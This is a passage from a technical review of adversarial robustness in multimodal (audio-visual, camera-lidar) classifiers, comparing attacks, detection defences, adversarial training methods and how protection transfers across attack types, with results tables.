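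Replacing the network's output with random values reduced accuracy under attack on EPIC-Kitchens to zero, so picking the right input matters a great deal on that dataset. It matters less on CMU-MOSI. When the sound was attacked, the random version scored 74.5% and the trained version 73.2%, though the trained version scored eight points higher when the video was attacked.

CMU-MOSI is also the only dataset with a comparison to adversarial training of the whole model. That model was 0.4 to 3.8 points more robust than odd-one-out, but scored only 61.2% on clean clips, against 82.0% for odd-one-out. The 61.2% is strange, because the same model scored 69.9% or more under every attack, and an attacker can always leave a clip unchanged. The comparison may therefore overstate how much full adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

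### What two modalities can reveal

An ordinary audio-visual classifier has only two inputs. If the sound suggests a dog and the picture suggests a violin, the mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which input is wrong. With a third input, the classifier could go with the two that agree.

Suppose attacks on sound and picture are equally likely and produce the same kind of mismatch. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sound was attacked is then one half, and the same is true of the picture. The fusion layer would therefore weight the sound-only and picture-only networks equally, which amounts to averaging their answers. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested a model that averages the scores of three single-modality networks, and an attack on any one of them left verb accuracy below 0.5%.

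A defender could use outside knowledge to judge whether the sound or the picture was attacked. If a burglar can play sounds near a home camera but can't alter its video, an attack on the sound is much more likely. If it is nine times as likely, the probability that the sound was attacked is 0.9. The perturbed features might also look unusual on their own. The odd-one-out network trains on labelled attacks, so it could learn to spot such traces without comparing sound and picture. But if it relies on traces of familiar attacks, it could miss a new one.

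Extracting a third input from the video helps less than it seems to, because motion is normally computed from the frames, so an attacker who edits the video file changes both. The same is true of KITTI's camera image and the depth map made from camera views. The experiments perturb one input of each pair and keep the other clean, which an attacker could do only by altering the inputs after the system has separated them.

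The vote can work against the defender. If an attacker makes both the frames and the motion look like violin playing, the barking is outvoted, and the model would discard the only clean input. Yang, Lin and colleagues limit their claims to attacks on one input out of three or more and leave attacks on several inputs to future work.

### Speech that doesn't match the lips

In speech, sound and picture are closely correlated. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) expected adversarial noise to weaken this correlation, and looked for that weakening to detect attacks on a system that recognises words from a speaker's voice and face.

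Their detector is SyncNet, a separate network that judges whether sound and lips are synchronised:

1. Take five frames of video and compute their features.
2. Compare them with the audio features at every shift $s$ within one second either way, and call the distance $D(s)$.
3. Combine the results over the whole clip and compute the confidence score

$$C = \mathrm{median}_s\, D(s) - \min_s D(s)$$

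4. Raise an alarm if $C$ is below a threshold.

If the distances at five shifts are 12, 11, 4, 10 and 12, the median is 11 and the minimum is 4, so $C$ is 7. One shift clearly fits better than the rest. If an attack changes the distances to 11, 10, 8, 10 and 11, $C$ falls to 2.

Ma and colleagues attacked both sound and picture, with full knowledge of the speech recogniser. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random attacked clip looks more suspicious than a random clean one. A useless detector scores 0.5. On Lip Reading in the Wild, a set of 500 words cut from BBC programmes, the recogniser got 97.2% of clean clips right. These results use the largest and smallest budgets they tried:

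| Attack | Budget | Recogniser's accuracy (%) | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Largest | 10.4 | 0.99 |
| FGSM | Smallest | 38.3 | 0.83 |
| Iterated FGSM | Largest | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| Iterated FGSM | Smallest | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The detector works best against crude attacks. Iterated FGSM with the smallest perturbation budget is the hardest to detect, and it still severely degrades the recogniser's accuracy. On GRID, a set of six-word commands, the detector achieved AUCs of 0.74 to 0.90 against attacks that made the recogniser output a chosen sentence.

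With the best threshold, the detector had an $F_1$ score (a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms) of 0.71 on the hardest attack. If this meant that it caught 71% of attacks and wrongly flagged 29% of clean clips, and one clip in a thousand were an attack, about one alarm in 400 would be genuine. An alarm also doesn't give the right transcript or show which of the two inputs to distrust.

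The method would probably do worse on everyday events, because sound and picture match poorly in many clean Kinetics-Sounds clips. It also needs several frames, so it wouldn't work with the single frame that Tian and Xu use.

### Features that are dissimilar on purpose

Tian and Xu change how the classifier learns its features. They reason that an attacker has less room to move a clip into another class if the features of each class form a tight cluster. One way to get tight clusters would be to make the audio and visual features alike. But each modality also carries information that the other lacks, and forcing them together could destroy it. They therefore train the two to be dissimilar, adding the cosine similarity to the cross-entropy:

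$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{f_a \cdot f_v}{\max(\|f_a\|_2\,\|f_v\|_2,\ \eta)}$$

The constant $\eta = 10^{-8}$ only prevents division by zero. If the dog clip has a cross-entropy of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.8, its loss is 1.1. Lowering the similarity to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.4. The cross-entropy term still trains each modality to support the right class.

Cosine similarity can normally go down to −1, but both encoders end in ReLU units, which never output negative numbers, so here it can't fall below 0. It reaches 0 only if each of the 512 positions is zero in at least one of the two encoders' outputs, so the loss in effect pushes the encoders to represent sound and picture in different positions.

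The second part of the defence cleans up attacked features with a memory bank, a collection of features from $K$ clean training clips. The audio features form the columns of a matrix $M_a$ and the visual features those of $M_v$. For the sound, the defence looks for a few stored examples whose weighted sum comes close to the attacked features. If $\tilde{f}$ stands for those features and $w$ for the list of weights, one per stored clip, it chooses $w$ to minimise

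$$\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_k| \;+\; \big\|\tilde{f} - M_a w\big\|_2^2$$

The first term, with $\lambda = 0.1$, keeps most of the weights at zero. The cleaned audio features are $M_a w$, and the visual features are cleaned the same way with $M_v$. Tian and Xu found that averaging the cleaned and original features worked better than using the cleaned ones alone.

For example, suppose the bank holds a dog sound, $(1, 0, 0)$, and a violin sound, $(0, 1, 0)$, and the attacked features are $(0.9, 0.3, 0.2)$. The best weights are 0.85 and 0.25, so the cleaned features are $(0.85, 0.25, 0)$, and averaging them with the attacked features gives $(0.875, 0.275, 0.1)$. The third number, which matches nothing in the bank, drops by half, but the violin part barely changes. An attacker who moves the features towards real examples of another class would therefore keep most of the perturbation.

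The bank also does not use the agreement between sound and picture. Each column of $M_a$ comes from the same video as the matching column of $M_v$, but the defence rebuilds the sound and the picture separately. It can therefore rebuild the sound from dog clips and the picture from violin clips without detecting the conflict.

### Results, and a score for lopsided defences

On MIT-MUSIC under a joint FGSM attack, the undefended model was 15.4% accurate. The memory bank alone raised this to 20.2%, the dissimilarity loss alone to 36.5%, and the two together to 42.3%. Clean accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.4%.

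Comparing such defences is awkward because a model can look robust by ignoring one modality. A picture-only model is immune to every attack on the sound. Tian and Xu therefore propose relative improvement (RI), which also counts clean accuracy. For a defence $m$ and an undefended model $n$,

$$RI = (Clean_m + Avg_m) - (Clean_n + Avg_n)$$

where $Avg$ is the mean accuracy under attacks on the sound, the picture and both. They use it to judge PCL, an image defence that pulls the features of each class together and ends up relying almost entirely on the picture. Under FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, PCL has a slightly higher $Avg$ than the dissimilarity loss, at 51.9 against 51.0. But its clean accuracy is nearly eight points lower, so its RI is 9.6 against 16.4.

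The penalty is too small when attacks are strong. These are accuracies (%) on Kinetics-Sounds under MIM, with budgets of 0.06:

| Model | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Picture-only | 66.1 | 66.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| PCL | 64.5 | 63.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| Similar features | 71.4 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
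| Dissimilar features and memory bank | 71.3 | 44.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 15.5 |

The picture-only model gets an RI of 12.5 without any defence. It loses 6.3 points of clean accuracy but gains 18.8 points on average under attack, mostly because it does not use the attacked sound. PCL beats the full defence for a similar reason, although it is also better when the picture is attacked. Accuracy under a joint attack is more informative here, and it is only 10% for the full defence.

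The table also casts doubt on whether dissimilarity provides the protection. A version trained to make the features similar withstood the joint attack better than the full defence did (13.9% against 10.0%). On MIT-MUSIC and AVE the full defence was ahead by about three points, but it also used the memory bank.

### What the misalignment attack would do

The first two defences treat disagreement between sound and picture as a warning. Tian and Xu's defence instead lowers the similarity between audio and visual features, the same similarity that Zhang and colleagues lower with MMA to make attacks stronger. Both approaches to defence can make sense, because dissimilar features don't have to disagree about the label. If a bark always gives $(1, 0)$ and a picture of a dog always gives $(0, 1)$, the cosine similarity is 0, but another network can easily learn that the two belong together.

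Results from the odd-one-out network support this. Yang, Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the raw features from separate encoders with the class scores of single-modality models, which are directly comparable across modalities. Detection of attacked frames on EPIC-Kitchens fell from 73.4% to 54.7%. The network apparently doesn't need the modalities to share a common space, so it might work on Tian and Xu's dissimilar features too.

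Nobody seems to have run MMA by itself on any of the three defences, so its likely effects are a matter of inference:

- **Odd-one-out network.** MMA could backfire, because pushing sound and picture apart may make the perturbed input easier to identify. But the network doesn't measure cosine similarity, and MMA might change features that it ignores. MMA also normally perturbs both sound and picture, which this defence doesn't claim to handle.
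- **Synchrony detection.** SyncNet computes its own features, so lowering the similarity inside the classifier needn't affect it. If the change did carry over, the distance at the correct shift would grow, $C$ would fall and the alarm would sound. TIA could have the same effect, since steady features make every shift look alike.
- **Dissimilar features.** MMA would have little left to do. If training has brought the similarity down to 0.05 and it can't go below 0, MMA can lower it by at most another 0.05. The attacker could still raise the classification loss as usual, so this would take away MMA's advantage without making the model robust.

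### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a defence that checks agreement, the natural choice is to reverse the sign of MMA and keep the agreement high while changing the label:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \mu\, A(x_v + \delta_v,\ x_a + \delta_a)$$

Here $A$ is the quantity the defence measures and $\mu$ is its weight. For synchrony detection, $A$ would be the confidence score $C$. For the odd-one-out network, it would be the log-probability that all inputs are clean.

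An attacker may be able to forge agreement between sound and picture. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024) describes CrossFire, which perturbs an image or a sound until its features match those of the attacker's chosen target. To match an image to a target of another kind, CrossFire first converts the target into an image. It had a high success rate on six datasets, and standard defences did little to stop it, though it struggled with targets that contain several elements. An attacker could use the same approach to make the dog's picture match a violin's sound. However, the models CrossFire attacked had none of these three defences.

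Gradient masking is another reason to test with adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues describe it as a defence that builds a model without useful gradients. Suppose a defender rounds every sound sample to the nearest 0.01. A tiny change to a sample then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. The model looks robust, but an attacker can compute the gradient without the rounding step and apply a perturbation of 0.06, which is large enough to remain after rounding.

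The choice of attack made a large difference for the gated fusion model on EPIC-Kitchens. The model classified 56.9% of verbs correctly when the attack on the frames came from a separate picture-only model, but 26.0% when the attack used its own gradients. For the odd-one-out model, the figures were 58.0% and 48.0%. The attack that used the model's own gradients was stronger in both cases, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking, although a better search might lower the 48.0% further.

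The memory bank is more worrying. It sets small weights to exactly zero, so small changes to the input have no effect on them. An attacker could still compute gradients through the bank, because the algorithm that finds the weights is differentiable and the averaging step passes half of the original features through. Tian and Xu don't say whether their attacks did this. If the attacks bypassed the bank, the robust accuracies are probably too high.

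The tests of the three defences covered different kinds of attacker:

| Defence | Attack used the defence's gradients | Attack on several inputs at once | Attack also tried to preserve agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out network | Yes | No | Only indirectly |
| Synchrony detection | No | Yes | No |
| Dissimilarity loss and memory bank | Unclear for the bank | Yes | No |

The odd-one-out model gives an attacker an indirect reason to preserve agreement. If the network detects the perturbed input, the model ignores it and the classification loss stays low, so an attacker trying to raise that loss has a reason to avoid detection. This is weaker than explicitly aiming for agreement. Preserving agreement matters less against the third defence, which never checks it.

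Zhang and colleagues later attacked Tian and Xu's defence with TMA, and the defence was in the group that trailed adversarial training by 10.9 points. TMA tries to lower the agreement between sound and picture, so even this test didn't involve an attacker who preserves it. Zhang and colleagues also list the odd-one-out method among the defences to compare, but leave it out of the results. No later test against an attacker who preserves the agreement is known for the odd-one-out network or the synchrony detector, though one may exist.

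## Does training against one attack protect against another?

Suppose a defender has trained the dog-barking classifier with PGD, and the classifier then faces an attack not used in training. The new attack may change a different modality, such as the sound when training perturbed only the picture. It may stay within the same budgets but use a different objective, as TIA and MMA do. Or it may make changes the budgets did not allow, such as delaying the soundtrack.

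Joint training with an exact inner maximisation would protect against attacks that use a new modality or a new search objective, but not against attacks that add a delay. In practice the maximisation is inexact, so only experiments can show how much protection carries over, and few experiments use sound and pictures together.

### Training on one modality, attack on the other

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested detectors that use camera and lidar data to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They built two versions of YOLOv4, a standard detector. The early-fusion version adds two lidar maps to the image's three colour channels and processes all five in a single network. The late-fusion version runs a separate network for each sensor and joins their features near the end. They trained the detectors against single-step FGSM attacks from a random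 start and tested them against PGD attacks.

Wang and colleagues trained an early-fusion model, which used camera and lidar data, on attacks that could change any pixel of the camera image. The model became much less robust to lidar attacks. Training on lidar attacks also tended to lower robustness to image attacks, though by less. After the training on image attacks, the model's mean average precision on 202 unattacked frames from Waymo, a driving dataset, fell from 0.361 to 0.200, below what the camera alone (0.322) and lidar alone (0.238) had scored.

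Part of this loss is probably due to lower accuracy on clean frames. An attacker can always leave the lidar data unchanged, so a model that scores 0.200 on clean frames is unlikely to score higher under a lidar attack. The size of the loss also depends on the dataset. On KITTI, the same training lowered early fusion's clean score only from 0.478 to 0.411.

Training on image attacks often failed to protect against image attacks too. Early fusion trained on full-image attacks did worse under them than the version without adversarial training, except at attack budgets so large that every model did badly. After the same training, late fusion drew boxes much larger than the cars. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the attack. Their attacks target the position of the boxes, so the training may have favored huge boxes because they can still cover the car when their position shifts.

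Joint training helped slightly. Jointly trained early fusion did better than its standard version, trained without adversarial examples, under attacks on the whole image or the whole lidar scan. Late fusion still did worse than its standard version under image attacks, and every jointly trained model did worse than its standard version under lidar attacks confined to the boxes around cars.

Joint training worked best with attacks confined to those boxes. This version nearly always did better than joint training with attacks on the whole input, even when the test attack covered the whole input. This shouldn't happen if training solves the min-max problem exactly, because the confined attacks are a subset of the whole-input attacks. Apparently a model can learn more from a smaller set of attacks if the larger set is too hard for it.

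### How much of this applies to sound and pictures

An audio-visual classifier could suffer the same trade-off between modalities. In the linear example with two classes, adversarial training on the picture alone shifted weight to the sound and left the joint attack as strong as before. But a classifier doesn't output boxes that can be inflated, so it lacks one likely cause of the detectors' bad results. Most audio-visual models also resemble late-fusion ones, in which training against full-image attacks at least improved robustness to those attacks.

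Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran a closer test while developing VARMAT. They used CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset with video, sound and text, and four single-step training methods. FGSM-RS is the random-start method of Wong and colleagues. FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP start from perturbations found in earlier epochs, and FGSM-PCO adds a loss that helps a collapsed model recover. In one variant, they trained only on attacks on the video features, which were the most vulnerable in the undefended model. These are the accuracies (%) under a PGD attack on all three modalities:

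| Method | Trained on attacks on all three | Trained on attacks on video only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.8 | 51.9 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.8 | 60.0 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7 | 65.0 |

The undefended model scored 0.0%, so video-only training gave most of the protection of joint training, and slightly more than joint training for FGSM-PCO. This looks much better than the detector results. However, a joint attack may do most of its damage through the most vulnerable modality, in which case protecting the video is enough to withstand it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't report an attack on the sound alone after video-only training, which would show whether the sound gained any protection.

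### Moving the budget to the weaker modality

VARMAT stands for vulnerability-aware robust multimodal adversarial training. It starts from an estimate of how much damage an attack can do through each modality. Let $x_m$ be the features of modality $m$ and $g_m$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The attacker may change each modality by up to $\lambda w_m \|x_m\|$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the attack and the shares $w_m$ add up to 1. A step of that size along the gradient raises the loss by about

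$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\, \|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|$$

The product $\|g_m\|\|x_m\|$ is the modality's estimated vulnerability. One forward and one backward pass give it for every modality.

An indiscriminate attack sets all the shares equal. The reallocated attack divides each vulnerability by their total to get a fraction $p_m$, and then sets

$$w_m = \frac{e^{p_m/T}}{\sum_k e^{p_k/T}}$$

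The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the budget concentrates on the most vulnerable modality. Suppose the sound and picture features of the dog clip both have norm 10, and their gradients have norms 0.2 and 0.6. The vulnerabilities are then 2 and 6, so the fractions are 0.25 and 0.75. At $T = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the sound gets 0.27 of the budget and the picture gets 0.73. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.49, compared with 0.40 for equal shares. Putting the whole budget on the picture would raise the estimate to 0.60, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the changes grow, which is a reason to keep some of the budget on the sound.

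Besides being a better search, this attack can exceed the limit a defender set for one modality, because only the total is fixed. In the example, the picture features can move by 0.5 with equal shares and by 0.73 after reallocation. TIA and MMA keep to a separate limit for each modality, so results for the reallocated attack are only a rough guide to how well they would work.

Here are the accuracies (%) on CMU-MOSEI at $\lambda = 0.5$. An example counts as correct only if the model got it right both before and after the attack. The last two columns are for models trained with VARMAT's gradient penalty.

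| Method | PGD | Reallocated PGD | PGD, with penalty | Reallocated PGD, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 | 55.12 | 68.49 | 64.91 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77 | 58.86 | 68.58 | 65.00 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 | 58.65 | 67.46 | 64.20 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 | 53.63 | 65.58 | 58.15 |

Most of the protection measured with PGD carries over to the attack that reallocates the budget. The undefended model scores 0.00% under both. FGSM-PCO loses 8.1 points under the second attack, while FGSM-RS loses only 0.6. FGSM-PCO scores six points higher than FGSM-RS under PGD but slightly lower under the reallocated attack, so a defender who tested with PGD alone would choose FGSM-PCO.

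### The gradient penalty

VARMAT doesn't train on the reallocated attack. It trains on ordinary single-step attacks and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Reg} = \beta \sum_m \|g_m\|$$

The gradients come from the clean example, and $\beta$ is 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI and 50 for the other datasets. A modality with a larger gradient contributes more to the penalty, so reducing the model's sensitivity to that modality lowers the penalty more. Penalising only the most vulnerable modality at each epoch worked less well, with 62.6% to 66.8% under PGD.

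The penalty raised accuracy under both attacks for all four methods, but it didn't consistently narrow the accuracy gap between the two attacks. For FGSM-RS, the gap grew from 0.6 to 3.6 points. On UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset, the gap narrowed clearly only for FGSM-PCO, from 5.4 to 1.5 points. The penalty seems to make models more robust in general, rather than specifically against attacks that concentrate on one modality.

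Training directly on the reallocated attack gave much worse results. Accuracy under PGD was 35.5% for FGSM-RS, 17.5% for FGSM-EP, 52.1% for FGSM-MEP and 26.6% for FGSM-PCO, in each case lower than with ordinary training by the same method. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that budgets that change from epoch to epoch don't work well with methods that reuse old perturbations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM-RS reuses none and still lost 20 points. An attack that is stronger in testing is therefore not always better for training, which is a reason for caution about training on TMA as well.

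### When the attack changes features instead of clips

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried penalising the full vulnerability, $\|g_m\|\|x_m\|$. This looked like the best defence of all. With FGSM-RS, it scored 75.83% under PGD on the features, almost as high as on clean data. They suspected that the model had overfitted to this kind of attack, so they moved the attack from the features to the input itself:

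| Method | Product penalty, feature attack | Product penalty, input attack | VARMAT, feature attack | VARMAT, input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83 | 7.15 | 68.49 | 9.58 |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52 | 29.51 | 68.58 | 50.03 |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31 | 13.74 | 67.46 | 39.33 |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80 | 2.76 | 65.58 | 53.67 |

The feature attacks use $\lambda = 0.5$ and the input attacks $\lambda = 0.1$, but the first is a share of the features and the second a share of the input, so these values don't show which attack is stronger. The models' ranking under each attack matters more. The product penalty does better in every comparison under feature attacks and worse in every one under input attacks. Even among the VARMAT models, FGSM-PCO moves from last under feature attacks to first under input attacks, where FGSM-RS falls to 9.58%.

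A feature attack skips the encoder, which is a serious limit. It may find feature values that no real sound or picture could produce. It can also miss a weakness in the encoder, such as letting a faint hiss move the features much further than the attack allows. Input attacks are closer to what an attacker would do, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues admit that theirs may push inputs outside their natural range. They also give no input-attack results for models without a penalty, so it isn't clear how much VARMAT itself helped.

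A model can also lower the gradient penalty without becoming more robust, so a low penalty alone is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose an encoder outputs features ten times larger and the next layer has weights ten times smaller. The model gives the same answers and is just as easy to attack, because the attack budget is proportional to the features' size, but the gradients and the penalty are ten times smaller. This rescaling wouldn't change accuracy under attack, so it can't explain the gains in the experiments.

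### Results for sound and images

AVMNIST, which pairs handwritten digits with sound, is the only VARMAT dataset with just images and audio, and the results on it are poor. At $\lambda = 0.5$, PGD reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 69.0% to 0.1%. Without the penalty, none of the four training methods exceeded 1.8% under PGD. The best result with the penalty was 11.1%, for FGSM-EP, whose clean accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.2%.

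The reallocated attack lowered the figures further, from 5.7% to 0.8% for FGSM-PCO with the penalty and from 11.1% to 8.5% for FGSM-EP with the penalty. The figures may be low because training used an attack strength of 0.01, a fiftieth of the strength in the test. The same mismatch was much less harmful on CMU-MOSEI, so it can't be the full explanation.

There is even less evidence for TIA and MMA, because Zhang and colleagues tested defended models only against TMA. PGD training was in the group that did best, so some protection probably carries over.

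Research on images also suggests that changing how an attack searches for perturbations does limited harm to adversarially trained models. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares adversarial training with purification, which cleans an input before classifying it. Adversarially trained models were more robust than earlier purification methods when the attack changed and the $\ell_\infty$ budget stayed the same, but they did badly against threats not included in training. The paper proposes its own purification method, so its favorable result for adversarial training is more believable than its criticism.

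### One encoder for many kinds of input

Newer models often place images, video, sound and text in a shared feature space. Such a model labels a sound by finding the class description whose features point in the most similar direction. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, tested three of these models. One of them, UniBind, correctly labelled 70.6% of clean recordings from ESC-50, a set of everyday sounds. AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255, reduced this to 1.5%.

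For their defence, they froze the encoders and put a small trainable network after each one:

1. Train the small network to reproduce the encoder's output on clean data.
2. Create attacked examples with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, and a budget of 8/255.
3. Train the small network on these examples until their features match the right class descriptions.

The test used all four AutoAttack attacks, three of which were not used in training. One uses a different loss, one looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and one makes random changes without using gradients. This could have been a good test of whether protection carries over to other attacks, but the results are hard to believe because accuracy rose as the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. The defended model correctly labelled 40.1% of clean ESC-50 recordings, 35.4% at a budget of 2/255, 45.6%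 at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255.

A real worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, and a larger budget shouldn't help the defender. Perhaps the attacks targeted only the original encoder, and the new network had learned to recognise their typical traces. That would make this a test of attack transfer, which is much easier to pass.

The design also makes it impossible to test whether protection transfers between modalities. Each modality has its own small network and the encoders never change, so training on attacked sound can't affect how the model handles pictures. Liao and colleagues leave $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and spatial attacks to future work.

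### Training on several sets of changes

If a defender already knows of several sets of permitted changes, training can include them all. Let $\ell_i$ be the worst-case loss on a clip under changes from set $S_i$, with $N$ sets in total. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed two ways to combine them:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\, \ell_i(\theta)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)\Big]$$

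Training on the maximum loss uses only the most damaging attack on each clip, whereas training on the average loss uses one example from every set of perturbations. If the dog clip has a loss of 0.4 under small perturbations and 1.6 under delays, the maximum is 1.6, from the delayed clip alone, and the average is 1.0, from both versions.

The average loss can be low even when the loss for one set is high, but the maximum is low only if the loss is low for every set. Training on either requires about the same amount of computation. With two sets and ten attack steps for each, the maximum takes at least 21 passes and the average 22, compared with 11 for ordinary PGD training.

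Maini and colleagues (2020) merge the attacks into one search, called multi steepest descent (MSD), which produces a single perturbation. At every step it tries a move for each perturbation set, keeps the one that gives the highest loss, and continues from there.

None of these methods covers an attacker who combines changes from different sets. As with joint attacks on sound and picture, a classifier may still label a clip correctly after a delay or a small perturbation alone, but not after both. To cover this case, the defender has to add a set of clips that are both delayed and perturbed.

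### Unforeseen attacks on video

Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, tested classifiers of silent video against four attacks. PGD changes every pixel by up to 4/255. The other three change only some pixels, but can change them by any amount. The patch attack alters a 30-by-30-pixel square at a random place in each frame, the border attack alters a strip 10 pixels wide around the edge, and the speckle attack alters 100 scattered pixels. Each frame is 112 by 112 pixels, so these attacks can alter about 7%, 33% and 1% of it, respectively.

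They trained a separate model on each attack, using UCF-101, and tested it on all four. These are the accuracies (%):

| Trained on | Clean | PGD | Patch | Border | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| PGD | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 |
| Patch | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
| Border | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Speckle | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 |

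Training against either PGD or the speckle attack protects well against the other, although PGD makes tiny changes everywhere and the speckle attack makes large changes in a few places. PGD training works nearly as well against speckles as training on speckles does, but it is almost useless against patches and borders.

Training on patches gives 54.0% against borders, but training on borders gives only 3.9% against patches. This is probably because patches appear anywhere, including near the edge, whereas the border never moves. A model trained on borders can learn to ignore the edge of the frame, which doesn't help against a patch in the middle.

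Lo and Patel then trained on a mix of clean videos, PGD and patches, and held out borders and speckles as unforeseen attacks. In the last column, a video counts only if the model labels it correctly when clean and under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Patch | Border | Speckle | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| Maximum | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
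| MSD | 70.2 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 56.0 | 0.7 |
| MultiBN | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |

Training on more attacks can weaken the protection against an unforeseen one. Patch training alone gave 54.0% against borders, but averaging it with PGD gave 18.5%. On a second network, a Wide ResNet, the average gave only 3.5%. The maximum did worse than the average in the last column, even though it is designed for the worst attack. Training with MSD gave little resistance to patches, although it included them.

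Lo and Patel's own method, MultiBN, keeps separate batch normalisation layers for clean videos, for attacks like PGD and for attacks like patches, and shares the rest of the network. A small second network sets the weight of each set of layers for each video. MultiBN handles an unforeseen attack well only if the attack resembles a known group, as borders resemble patches.

An attacker could try to fool the small network too. Lo and Patel tested this by adding the small network's loss to the attack's objective, but every weighting they tried made the attack weaker than it was without that loss. Most tests used only five attack steps, so a longer or better-designed search might do more damage.

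For an audio-visual model, TMA would presumably fall in the PGD group because it stays within the same budgets. A delayed soundtrack resembles neither group, so MultiBN would have to treat it as either clean or the wrong kind of attack.

### Larger budgets and attacks nobody planned for

Changing the budget is the simplest way to change the set of permitted perturbations. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained image models with PGD at different budgets and found that robustness carried over poorly. Models trained at small budgets failed against stronger attacks. Training at large budgets reduced accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks, even though a large budget includes every perturbation that a small one allows.

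This is consistent with the theory. A model that resists a large perturbation of a particular clip also resists smaller ones, but training at a large budget may reduce the number of clips the model classifies correctly before any perturbation. According to the paper, training one model for each budget avoids the problem, but the amount of training grows with the number of budgets.

In some cases a defender can prove that protection extends to a new set of perturbations. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work by Croce and Hein, who derived certificates for all $\ell_p$ norms from certificates for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ alone. A linear classifier shows why this is plausible. If two perturbations each leave the margin positive, so does any weighted average of them, and averages of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations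 include many outside both budgets. The argument doesn't cover delays, because averages of small perturbations are also small.

The same paper distinguishes defences against attacks known in advance from defences against unforeseen ones. A common approach to unforeseen attacks is to add a penalty during training and hope that the robustness generalises. The paper studies a third option, adapting an existing model whenever a new threat appears. This suits a defender who can update the model quickly, but the model remains vulnerable to each new attack until someone notices it.

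### The missing table

Lo and Patel's first table is what audio-visual research needs, with training attacks in the rows and test attacks in the columns. Zhang and colleagues report only these parts of it:

| Training | PGD | TIA | MMA | TMA | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Iterated FGSM only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PGD | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| TIA | No | No | No | No | No |
| MMA | No | No | No | No | No |
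| TMA, with sampled frames and curriculum | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delay | No | No | No | No | No |

A full version needs one more row, for training on PGD and delays together, and two more columns. One would show accuracy on clean clips, and the other would count the clips that a model labels correctly under every attack, like the last column in Lo and Patel's second table. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses a wider grid for images, with clean images, ordinary corruptions such as noise, and four attacks under each of three norms.

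The models must process several frames for TIA to apply. They should include both sum and concatenation fusion, since the strength of MMA may depend on the fusion method. All the small-perturbation attacks should use the same two budgets, one for the waveform or spectrogram and one for the pixels.

Equal computation is harder to arrange. Ten-step PGD on a 30-frame clip uses 330 frame passes, but TMA with three transformed copies of each frame can run only three steps within that limit. A delay attack can compute the visual features once and reuse them for every delay, which leaves most of its frame passes for extra epochs. Since longer training can cause robust overfitting, each model should be saved at the epoch where it is most accurate on validation clips under the attack it was trained against. Using PGD accuracy to choose the epoch for every model would favour the PGD-trained model.

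Every test attack should use the gradients of the model it is attacking and run from several random starts. The attacks should also be adaptive, for example by running MMA with its sign reversed or finishing a TMA search with a few steps on the classification loss alone. If the model takes a waveform, delay tests should include every whole-sample shift, because 10-millisecond steps would skip several full cycles of a 440 Hz tone.

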